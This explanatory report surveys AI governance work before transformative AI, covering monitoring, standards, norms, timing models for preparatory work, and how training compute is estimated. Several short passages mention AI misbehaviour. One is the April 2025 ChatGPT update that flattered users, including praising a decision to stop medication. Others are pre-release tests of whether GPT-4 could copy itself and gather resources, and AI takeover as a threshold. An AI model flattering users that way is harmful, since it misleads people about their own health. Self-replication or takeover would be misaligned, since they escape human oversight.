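# Governance work before transformative AI: monitoring, standards and norms

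## What is governance work before transformative AI?

Governance work before transformative AI is preparation for very capable AI systems before they exist. It includes tracking how fast AI is progressing, writing technical standards, establishing safety norms among the companies that build AI, and giving governments the staff, information and powers they would need to act. Civil servants, company employees, academics and members of standards committees all do some of it. They start early because the work can take a long time to produce usable results, and the arrival of the technology would not make it go much faster. For example, a ministry that wants to test AI models has to hire people who know how, and a committee that wants to standardize a test procedure has to get competing companies to agree on one.

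### The main terms

The usual meaning of "transformative AI" goes back to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. That leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed version, under which any one of these would count:

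- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of all wages, at roughly what human workers cost.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre that drives such a transition itself.

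None of these requires a humanlike mind. A system that outperformed people in only a few areas could qualify if those areas mattered enough. Transformative AI therefore differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can.

People tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Business writers also call AI transformative when it changes how firms operate, an effect that *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) places far below an industrial revolution. Even antibiotics, which turned many deadly infections into minor illnesses and made surgeons willing to attempt riskier operations, were a smaller change than the one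 Karnofsky had in mind.

Governance is broader than government. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019) describes it as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. AI governance is the set of norms, laws, institutions and processes that shape how people build and use AI, while AI safety deals with the technical side of building systems that behave well. In aviation, designing a wing would correspond to safety work, and airspace treaties, national regulators, airline procedures and pilots' expectations of one another would correspond to governance.

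*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) distinguishes measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. For example, a mechanic who inspects one engine is measuring, while an airline that checks its flight data after every trip for a rise in hard landings is monitoring.

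A standard is a written, agreed specification of how to build, test or manage something. For example, DO-178C is a standard for aircraft software, written by a committee of manufacturers, regulators and other specialists. The US aviation regulator accepts it as one way to show that software meets the legal requirements. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then prove that the method is good enough.

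A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people uphold through reputation and mutual pressure, whether or not the law requires it. One norm in aviation is that a junior pilot should speak up when the captain is making a mistake. Airlines began training crews to do this around 1980, after accidents in which a subordinate noticed the danger but did not press the captain about it. Regulators later made the training compulsory.

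### From a test to a law

These kinds of work depend on one another. Measurement shows people what to worry about. Companies then try out precautions, and the ones that spread become norms and candidate rules. Standards committees write these down in enough detail for outsiders to follow, and legislators can make the standards binding without drafting the engineering detail themselves.

Measurement comes first because, according to Whittlestone and Clark, calling a group of experts together, as governments often do to learn about a technology, is too slow and too improvised for AI. They added that officials will only see many of the questions worth asking such a group if they are already monitoring AI continuously.

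Measurement can do some good on its own. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial face-analysis systems, including IBM's, worked unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found large demographic differences in performance. As Whittlestone and Clark point out, Gender Shades had built on a dataset and a method from NIST, so a modest public investment in measurement had proved useful in a way its funders probably hadn't planned. But both studies were occasional audits, so neither provided a running record of whether the systems were getting better.

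Testing AI models before release has gone through all the stages, beginning with measurement. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test whether the model could copy itself to other computers and gather resources on its own, though no law required this. The testers found that it could not do so effectively. Their team later became METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete.

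Pre-release testing became a norm over the following year. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that their own staff and outsiders would test their models before release. In May 2024 sixteen companies from several continents made similar promises at a summit in Seoul. A company that skipped testing after making such a promise would be breaking a public commitment, though not a law.

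A promise to "test" a model doesn't specify which dangers to look for, how many attempts to make, what tools the model may use, who runs the test, or what result should delay a release. A standard settles these points in writing. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI that covers many of them. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies and civil society groups, so it serves partly as a standard even though it didn't come from a standards body. The legal stage is the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with tests in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

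European legislators adopted the Act in 2024, a year before the code, and the Act requires evaluation by standardised protocols, most of which did not yet exist. So the chain shows how the steps depend on each other but is a poor guide to their order. If legislators go first, somebody has to write the missing document with a deadline already set.

Results from September 2026 illustrate how much that document can matter. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released that month, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI agents explore unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal themselves. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. If a law applied to any model that scored above 80%, a setting in the test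 software would determine whether it covered Astra.

Monitoring in turn depends on standards and laws. Two companies' test results are comparable only if both followed the same written procedure, and a government may need a law before it can see any results. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, recommends compulsory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, along with protection for whistleblowers. It argues that without such rules a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

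### Where the idea came from

The research field took shape in the late 2010s, largely around Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who moved from Yale to Oxford. At a conference in Boston in 2017, Dafoe said that superhuman AI in strategically relevant areas was likely to arrive "in the next several decades", and that some experts thought it would take two. Others at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had been writing about superintelligence for years. The new group, the Center for the Governance of AI, concentrated on politics and institutions. Dafoe put its size at almost a dozen people in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, and the annual report from GovAI (2018) described the field as "in its infancy".

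*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) gave the field its first broad research agenda. Dafoe asks readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push would give it superhuman capabilities within 6 to 24 months in strategic areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research. Nobody would know which capability was coming first or how hard it would be to make safe. He asks what governments, companies and the public would then wish they had already learned and arranged. For Dafoe, the problem of AI governance was how to prepare for that scenario and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI.

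In 2018 this looked like preparation for a fairly distant event. The agenda cites a survey in which the median AI expert gave about a 10% chance that AI would be better than all humans at all tasks within a decade, and about 25% within two. Dafoe warned that these forecasts were not especially reliable, because the respondents were experts in AI, not forecasting. On the prediction site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time left until AGI later fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period. The field also grew into a profession with hundreds of practitioners, though its name had puzzled the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord when Dafoe first used it. But Matthijs Maas, in the literature review *Advanced AI Governance*, found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. People who had expected to have decades to develop those proposals may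 have had only years.

### Why "before" has no sharp edge

In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord compares the approach of advanced AI to a walk up a mountain whose peak rises through the clouds. The cloud is AGI, and the clear air above it is superintelligence. As the hikers climb, the haze thickens so gradually that no single step takes them into the cloud, yet at some point they are certainly inside it. The idea of being "inside the cloud" is still useful, most of all on the ground, when the hikers are planning their route and deciding to pack a rope, and least of all once they are in the haze.

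By late 2026 it was unclear whether AI was still pre-transformative, most of all in mathematics. On 15 November OpenAI published work on a decades-old obstacle to defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a discrete grid. The physicist Nathaniel Craig had supplied a strategy, and Astra led the detailed proof. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Anthropic's Claude, and the organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it the next day. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean-checked proof aimed at a 1979 conjecture that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, differ. Anthropic noted in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements in Lean match the mathematical claims in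 words. These dates come from VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

Some people in the industry say AGI is already here. After Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by the term. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who dates AGI to the first language models because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

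None of this settles whether AI is transformative, which depends on its effects on the world. Ord sets the threshold where AI could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* objected that these milestones are as vague as AGI, that they differ a good deal from one another, and that people will argue for years over whether AI has passed them. Ord conceded the vagueness but kept the milestones, because the forecast is meant to establish when preparation must be finished. A precise test, such as whether AI can replace 99% of fully remote jobs, would draw attention to the last 1%, where a human might stay on only because the law requires someone to be responsible.

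That seems right for planning. From here on, this report uses Ord's definition of transformative AI as AI capable enough to change civilisation on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. By this measure, it had not clearly arrived in December 2026. According to VentureBeat, people still set the agenda, supplied the opening strategies and had to interpret the output in the November results, which falls short of the unaided scientific work Karnofsky describes. A proof about prime numbers is also not yet a technology that transforms an economy, and much of the world's paid work is physical. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 years to 100, though that estimate predates the autumn's results.

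Some doubt should remain about whether the transition has begun, because people are bad at recognising such moments as they happen. Dafoe recalls that about ten years passed between the discovery of penicillin and a demonstration that convinced a major funder. In 1901, two years before the first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years. Historians might date the start of the transition to 2026 or earlier. "Before" is therefore a matter of degree, and how early it is depends on the task.

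### What people disagree about

People disagree about which tasks deserve the effort. Whittlestone and Clark argue that governments should invest in measurement and monitoring, because the results inform so many other decisions. A reader who replied to Ord's essay thinks that too few people are working to slow AI down, and that research on many of the other problems will achieve nothing if AI arrives soon.

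Another question is how early to begin. *The Closing Window* argues that governments need to anticipate the danger before anyone builds systems able to automate AI research, which could be well before any system is catastrophic in itself. Dafoe (2020) gives a reason against starting very early. That essay, *AI Governance*, which has the same main title as the agenda, predicts that a blueprint for international control of AI drafted many years ahead is almost guaranteed to fail, even if the people who attempt it learn something useful.

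The last dispute is over how much a task's value depends on when it is done. Ord and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt have each analysed this question in general terms. Ord thinks the arrival date of transformative AI is so uncertain that the world needs slow projects, such as founding a research field, as well as quick ones. One of the replies to *Broad Timelines* gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. It recommends that most people plan for an early arrival, because such work usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work planned for a late arrival does worse if AI comes early. If that is true of a given standard or monitoring scheme, its builders can largely ignore the forecasts; otherwise, they should use the forecasts to decide whether to start at all.

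## Why does it matter when the work is done?

The value of preparing for a technology depends on how much people know about it and how much they can still change. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out that knowledge of a technology tends to grow as the ability to change it shrinks. While a technology is new, governments can steer it fairly easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology as it is, and control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

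Cars fit the pattern, since governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before requiring controls on their emissions. But the controls eventually caught up, so the dilemma isn't absolute. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, concludes that industrial democracies handled many technological risks well. They did best when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of engine emits pollutants that chemists already understand. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where expert organisations could build safety into equipment, training and routines. Regulators had more trouble with harms whose causes were newly discovered, with risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with technologies whose uses are broad and hard to define.

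AI seems to belong at least partly with the difficult cases, because a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses and its effects depend heavily on how people use it. But it is more like nuclear power in that only a few companies train the most capable models. The article also warns that catching up late counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is reversible. Many people who work on transformative AI doubt that it would be, so they are reluctant to wait until the harms are obvious.

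### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked which parts of the work people should do first if they are going to spend decades reducing a risk to humanity's survival.

His reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a problem is, the harder it is to see what it will look like or what would help. He imagines someone who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the main danger, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Lawmakers have the same problem. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. ChatGPT came out the following year, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use.

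Ord also gives four reasons for starting early, and each has an equivalent in governance:

- Course setting means noticing that an effort is going in the wrong direction and changing it. Suppose a government is building a regulator that inspects finished AI products, when the main danger arises inside companies before release. Every year that passes before someone notices, the regulator hires more staff for the wrong job.
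- Self-improvement is a lasting gain in ability that takes little upkeep. A ministry whose staff learn to test AI models can use that skill on every later model.
- Growth is work that produces more work later. Ord thinks an early hour of recruiting people to a cause could well yield a hundred hours afterwards. A fellowship that places engineers in government has this effect if some of them go on to hire and train others.
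- Serial depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. A standards committee has to agree on what counts as a dangerous capability before it can agree on a test for it, and on the test before it can set a pass mark. Doubling the size of the committee doesn't remove any of those steps.

Ord is least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of suggested that it calls for a head start of a couple of years at most. The European committees writing standards for the AI Act have needed longer than that.

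He roughly estimated that, because of nearsightedness, specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. Nearsightedness affects money, political influence and committed supporters least, because people can redirect them once they understand the problem better. Similar reasoning supports the proposal that governments build regulatory capacity before they write detailed rules.

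These sizes are guesses, and they depended on AI being far away. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. That put most of the risk 25 to 35 years off. He advised concentrating on direction, skills and growth for about a decade, then shifting towards specific research. That decade ended in 2024, so on Ord's schedule the essay is no longer much of a reason to put off specific work.

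Even in 2014 he allowed some exceptions. Early research can show whether a risk is credible, and it can win enough academic respect to attract other researchers. A movement that stays abstract for too long also has trouble keeping its supporters.

### The case for preparing for early arrival

In his analysis, Ord says little about uncertainty over the deadline. If AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, only people working now can prepare for the 10-year case, while many others will have time to prepare for the 50-year case. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) built two simple models to see how much this matters.

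They start from an idea about problems of unknown difficulty. Suppose that some number of researcher-years will solve a problem and that anything less will fail, but nobody knows the number, even to the nearest factor of ten. In an essay on such problems, Cotton-Barratt suggests treating each factor of ten within the plausible range as equally likely. If the lowest plausible difficulty is *a* and the highest is *b*, then after *x* researcher-years

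chance of success = ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a problem that might need anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. That range contains four factors of ten, so each is worth 25 percentage points. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years raises the chance of success by 25 points, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000, which takes a thousand times as much extra work.

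The value of one more researcher-year is the slope of this curve:

extra chance of success = 1 / (*x* × ln(*b*/*a*))

The logarithm is a constant, so the value of extra work falls as 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work people will have done by the time they need the answer, including work they haven't started yet. In the example, an additional researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points when the total is 100, and about 0.011 when it is 1,000.

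Cotton-Barratt then compares two versions of the AI safety problem, using these symbols:

- S is the problem if roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015, and L is the problem if it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015.
- *p*(S) and *p*(L) are the probabilities of facing each.
- *r*(S) and *r*(L) are the total amounts of relevant work each problem will receive before its deadline.
- *n*(S) and *n*(L) are the relevance of a unit of work done today, compared with work done when AI is nearly here. These are the corrections for nearsightedness.
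- *m*(S) and *m*(L) are the chances that one extra unit of work today solves the problem.
- *v*(S) and *v*(L) are the expected values of that extra unit.

Extra work only pays off if the scenario happens, so *v* = *p* × *m* for each problem. By the 1/*x* rule, *m* is proportional to *n*/*r*. Dividing the value for S by the value for L gives

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

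The last fraction is upside down because more total work makes each extra unit worth less.

Cotton-Barratt asked a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for the inputs. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the late problem would receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as one on late arrival, even though late arrival was estimated to be more than four times as likely.

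This assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later, which Cotton-Barratt thinks is wrong. In the second model he goes to the other extreme, and work on each problem grows exponentially from what people have already done. Someone who raises the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success to a small total as to a huge one, so the arrival date stops mattering. What matters is how much one unit adds in percentage terms, and that depends on *h*, the amount of work done so far:

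*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S)

The median estimate was that late arrival had already received three times as much work as early arrival. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on late arrival was now worth about one and a half times as much as work on early arrival.

The models give different results because they represent the growth of the field differently. In the first, one person's contribution to preparing for late arrival becomes a small part of a very large total. In the second, the contribution attracts other people and grows along with the total. A memo on how to regulate one company's current model is close to the first case, and a university programme that trains regulators is closer to the second. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies between the two. He concludes that people preparing for late arrival should mainly try to attract more people and attention, and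 he tentatively suggests that the field should pay more attention to early arrival.

He also suspected that people would avoid such work for a less respectable reason. Few people want to spend twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance, because the effort will probably look foolish if the event doesn't happen. The field also faces some risk, because the public may be less willing to listen the next time if work on early arrival becomes prominent and AI then comes late.

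### How fragile the numbers are

The answer changes a good deal with the inputs. Five researchers estimated how much more work the late problem would receive, and their answers ran from 1.4 times to 30 times. Keeping the other medians fixed, the first model gives:

| Total work on the late problem, relative to the early one | Value of extra work on early arrival, relative to late arrival |
|---|---|
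| 1.4 times | 0.46 |
| 5 times | 1.65 |
| 10 times | 3.3 |
| 20 times | 6.6 |
| 30 times | 9.9 |

The preference switches at about three times. The ratio is 0.12 if all three inputs take their lowest estimates and 153 if they all take their highest. The models are more useful for identifying which questions matter than for answering them.

The probabilities have probably changed the most since 2015. Ord's 2026 forecast has a median of 2038, which puts more than half of the probability within the next 20 years. If early and late arrival are equally likely and the other medians stay the same, the first model gives 15 and the second gives 3, so both favour preparing for early arrival. But those other medians are eleven years old, and the 20-year dividing line, which Cotton-Barratt chose because the best strategies seemed to diverge there, is no longer very helpful. A planner choosing between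 preparing for arrival in 3 years and in 15 can use the same formula, but would need new estimates for every term.

Both models also leave out how good the future would be if the work succeeded. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tries to include this. One of its two authors estimated that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 29% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 than if that happened by 2027, and the other estimated 54% more. The main reason was that a very early transition seemed more likely to leave a handful of people in control of almost everything. Correcting for this would lower the 3.3 to between 2.1 and 2.6, a small change compared with the spread in the table. The authors also say that they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day.

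### Does the argument carry over to governance?

Cotton-Barratt built these models for technical safety research, but thought the underlying idea might also cover attempts to change a political system, such as lobbying. In a later post he extended it to campaigns for a range of related policies. That seems reasonable for something like an international treaty on AI, because nobody knows whether it would take ten dedicated diplomats or ten thousand. The idea fits less well when the size of the job is known. A ministry that needs 50 inspectors can estimate the cost, and the fortieth inspector may be about as useful as the tenth. If returns don't diminish at all, the last term of the first formula disappears and the result is 0.22 × 1.5 = 0.33, which favours preparing for late arrival by three to one.

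The first model's bigger omission is lead time. It assumes that work done today helps however soon AI arrives, but an unfinished treaty may be worth nothing. Suppose a treaty takes 10 years to negotiate and bring into force, and AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 20 years. The treaty would be ready in only half of the early cases, which cuts the ratio from 3.3 to 1.65. With a lead time of 15 years, the ratio falls to about 0.8, and preparing for late arrival becomes the better choice. Forethought's example of a long lead time is supporting candidates for state or junior national office, who may need a decade to reach more influential positions. Work on a standard that takes three years would lose much less of its value.

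The models also leave out work that does harm. While a research paper on the wrong problem mostly wastes its author's time, a law aimed at the wrong problem imposes costs every year, and the companies that have adapted to it may lobby to keep it. This is the strongest reason for legislators to wait, but it applies to some measures more than others. Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct cheaply, and Genus and Stirling stress that he had other remedies too, such as keeping several technical options open and designing systems to tolerate mistakes. For AI, a legislature could put an expiry date in a law, or leave the details of testing to a document that is easier to amend than a statute.

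Finally, Cotton-Barratt treats effort as something people can add at any time, but in politics that is often impossible. European legislators could add rules for general-purpose models because they were still negotiating the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared. If they had finished two years earlier, they would have had to reopen the law or write another one. Nobody can schedule such opportunities, so it helps to have proposals ready beforehand. A proposal also stays fairly useful until it is needed, and people can revise it as they learn more, so drafting one is much less risky than enacting it.

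### A check from a model of spending

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model that includes some of this political side. Cook and Corlouer wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from AI. In the model, a single funder controls all the philanthropic money for AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence, which includes getting policies passed. Unspent money earns a return. Research and influence add up to preparedness, and the chance of a good outcome rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A program searches for the spending plan with the best chance of success across all possible AGI arrival dates.

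The best plans spent between 5% and 35% of the funder's capital each year during the 2020s, while the actual rate was at most 3%. The best rate was 35% when the median arrival date for transformative AI was 2030 and the safety problem was hard. With an equally hard problem and a median of 2050, it was roughly 5% to 6.5%.

The assumptions about influence matter most for governance. Cook and Corlouer guessed that doubling a year's spending on influence produces only about 15% more influence, so a funder can't make up for ten years of low spending with one very large budget. They also guessed that a dollar bought 40% less influence in 2022 than in 2015, because more groups were competing for it, and that influence loses half its value in about three years. When influence faded or became more expensive quickly, and research was a poor substitute for it, the best plan was sometimes to spend heavily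 at once, even with a median arrival date of 2050 for transformative AI.

This agrees with Cotton-Barratt's first model that effort should move earlier, but the support is weak. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook, who supplied the estimates, spent as little as five minutes on some of them. The authors consider its poor handling of research by outsiders its biggest weakness, especially if AI arrives late. Their estimate of the available money also drew on the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the following month. In their model, a funder with less money should spend more slowly.

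The plan with the best timing usually did only 5% to 15% better than simply spending each year's investment returns, but Ord guesses that choosing the right kind of work can make a difference of factors of ten.

### Could later AI do the work instead?

A newer argument for waiting is that work that costs a salary today may cost very little in a few years, if AI becomes able to do research and administration as well as people can. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for donors spending most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself. Organisations now struggle to grow because they have to find and train staff, and AI workers could remove that obstacle. Donors' investments might also have grown 10- to 100-fold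 by then.

According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs grant programmes, thinks 30% to 50% would be better, partly because a donor who waits may account for less of the total given. A donor with a billion dollars might supply half of this year's relevant giving. If they wait for the money to grow tenfold, other donors' AI shares will have grown tenfold too, and ten billion dollars may be 1% of a trillion-dollar total. Manifund also argues that organisations need calendar time to work out what to do and to earn outsiders' trust. MacAskill has a similar worry, that good philanthropy may depend on real-world lessons that have to come one after another, however much thinking AI can do in between. More money cannot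 remove this limit, which is another case of Ord's serial depth.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, deals more directly with governance. They accept that some work should wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand has limited value beyond the next few years. But they think people can't leave everything to later systems, partly because some problems will arrive before AI can solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A more capable system built later would not help, because the group would control it.

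Other opportunities close early. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Negotiating a treaty, training officials and replacing a head of government can take years, and very capable AI wouldn't necessarily speed them up much.

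Some bargains are only possible while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of it, so both could gain by agreeing in advance to share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to sign. The winner would also have the means to break an earlier agreement, so an early promise is worth little unless the two sides can make it binding.

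Most governance tasks include some work that AI could take over and some that it couldn't easily speed up. An AI system might draft a testing standard overnight, but rival companies would still have to accept it. AI might help there too, by finding compromises the negotiators had missed, but committees would still keep to their schedules and ministers would still need to understand what they were signing. In monitoring, a later system could rerun tests on old models if someone had kept copies. It would have much more trouble finding out how people had used those models if nobody had recorded it at the time.

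Unfinished work may still be useful. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that in technical safety, even a hopelessly incomplete research plan can guide later AI researchers, so that people rely less on the AI's own judgement. A half-written standard could serve the same purpose. Officials would still need permission to use the AI, however, and Forethought warns that purchasing rules and worries about data privacy could prevent them from using it when it matters most. People need to change those rules beforehand.

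## What can be tracked, and how is it measured?

Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021 that governments keep a running record of what AI systems can do and how people use them. Officials then had nothing for AI comparable to the inflation figures they use to manage the economy or the traffic counts they use to plan roads.

### What governments were supposed to track

Whittlestone and Clark proposed monitoring both AI systems already in use and future ones. For systems in use, officials would test commercial products for bias, check how well they handled unfamiliar conditions, and record how widely they had spread through the economy. For future systems, officials would count research papers by field, follow scores on standard tests, and estimate how much computing power, data and money was going into the work. Whittlestone and Clark thought these inputs could sometimes give earlier warning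 than test scores. For example, computer-vision companies moved from training on millions of images to training on billions, which an observer could have taken as a sign that better products were coming.

They wanted governments to choose the questions and keep the data, even if contractors ran some of the tests. That way the civil service would gain people who understood the technology. Their main worry about carrying out the plan was that a government would set up a measurement office whose results never reached anyone making a decision. They therefore recommended starting with small pilot projects, each for a department that had asked for the answer. Their suggestions included:

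- holding competitions to measure progress in areas that matter for policy, such as finding weaknesses in widely used vision systems;
- checking which groups of people AI datasets represent, and paying for new data to fill the gaps;
- using publication records to find a country's strengths and weaknesses in AI research;
- tracking which economically important tasks AI systems are doing, and which industries are buying them;
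- recording cases in which AI has caused harm;
- working out who controls the talent, computing power and data that AI development needs.

Much of this now happens in some form. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a competition from 2023 to 2025 in which AI systems found and repaired software flaws. Stanford's AI Index was already counting papers in 2021 and still does. But groups outside government do a lot of the work that the proposal assigned to governments.

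Whittlestone and Clark said that governments would need no more information from a company than an ordinary customer could get. By 2026 this was the most dated part of their proposal, because companies were using their most capable models internally before any customer had access to them.

### How the three predictions turned out

Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions about what would happen if governments ignored the proposal. Governments adopted parts of it, and Britain and the United States announced testing institutes in 2023, so the years since the proposal are not a clean test of those predictions.

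They first predicted that companies would exploit the lack of measurement to release harmful AI, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. This was about half right. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that praised almost anything its users wrote, including, in one widely shared exchange, a decision to stop taking medication. Users noticed before officials did, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But OpenAI admitted that its release checks had included no test for flattery, so it hadn't taken advantage of what the government didn't know, because it didn't know either.

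The second prediction, which has held up best, was that companies would increasingly know things that governments didn't, that new products would surprise officials, and that hurried and badly informed laws would follow. ChatGPT surprised European legislators, who then settled the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in a negotiating session that ran over three days in December 2023. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared European, American and Chinese rules with the technology available to enforce them, and found that governments were requiring capability tests that nobody knew how to do comprehensively and reliably.

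Finally, they expected private companies to fund measurement that served commercial interests. OpenAI, for example, paid for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics built by the research institute Epoch AI, and could see most of the problems. Epoch AI disclosed this only around the time that OpenAI announced a record score on the test, in December 2024. But nonprofits with a public purpose have become more prominent than the prediction implied. METR, the group that grew out of the GPT-4 tests, says its job is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. It relies on companies mainly for access to their models and free use of them, which gives the companies a different kind of influence.

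### Estimating training compute

The easiest input to put a number on is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. For most language models, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The 6 is there because the computer does about six operations per parameter for each token. It uses two to multiply the parameter by a value and add the result to a running total, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

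Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1, a model it released in 2024. It had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission. Training Llama 3.1 took nearly four times that many.

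A second estimate comes from the hardware. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of up to about 989 trillion operations a second. The chips ran at roughly 40% of that speed. Converting the hours to seconds and multiplying by the actual speed gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about 16% more than the first method. A difference of that size rarely matters when the compute used to train leading models has grown several-fold a year.

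The numbers needed to estimate training compute are hard to get. OpenAI withheld both the size and the training data of GPT-4 in 2023, and most frontier developers now do the same for their best models. Outsiders have to rely on what they can learn about chip purchases, data centres and the length of the training run. Epoch AI maintains public databases of models, chips and data centres. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues pointed out that there was no way to verify even whether somebody was training a large model. One proposal was to build chips that report how many computations they perform.

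Compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, and a trained model can do better on a hard problem if it spends longer working on it. A legal threshold fixed at 10²⁵ operations therefore corresponds to increasingly capable models over time, and a capable model could eventually fall below it.

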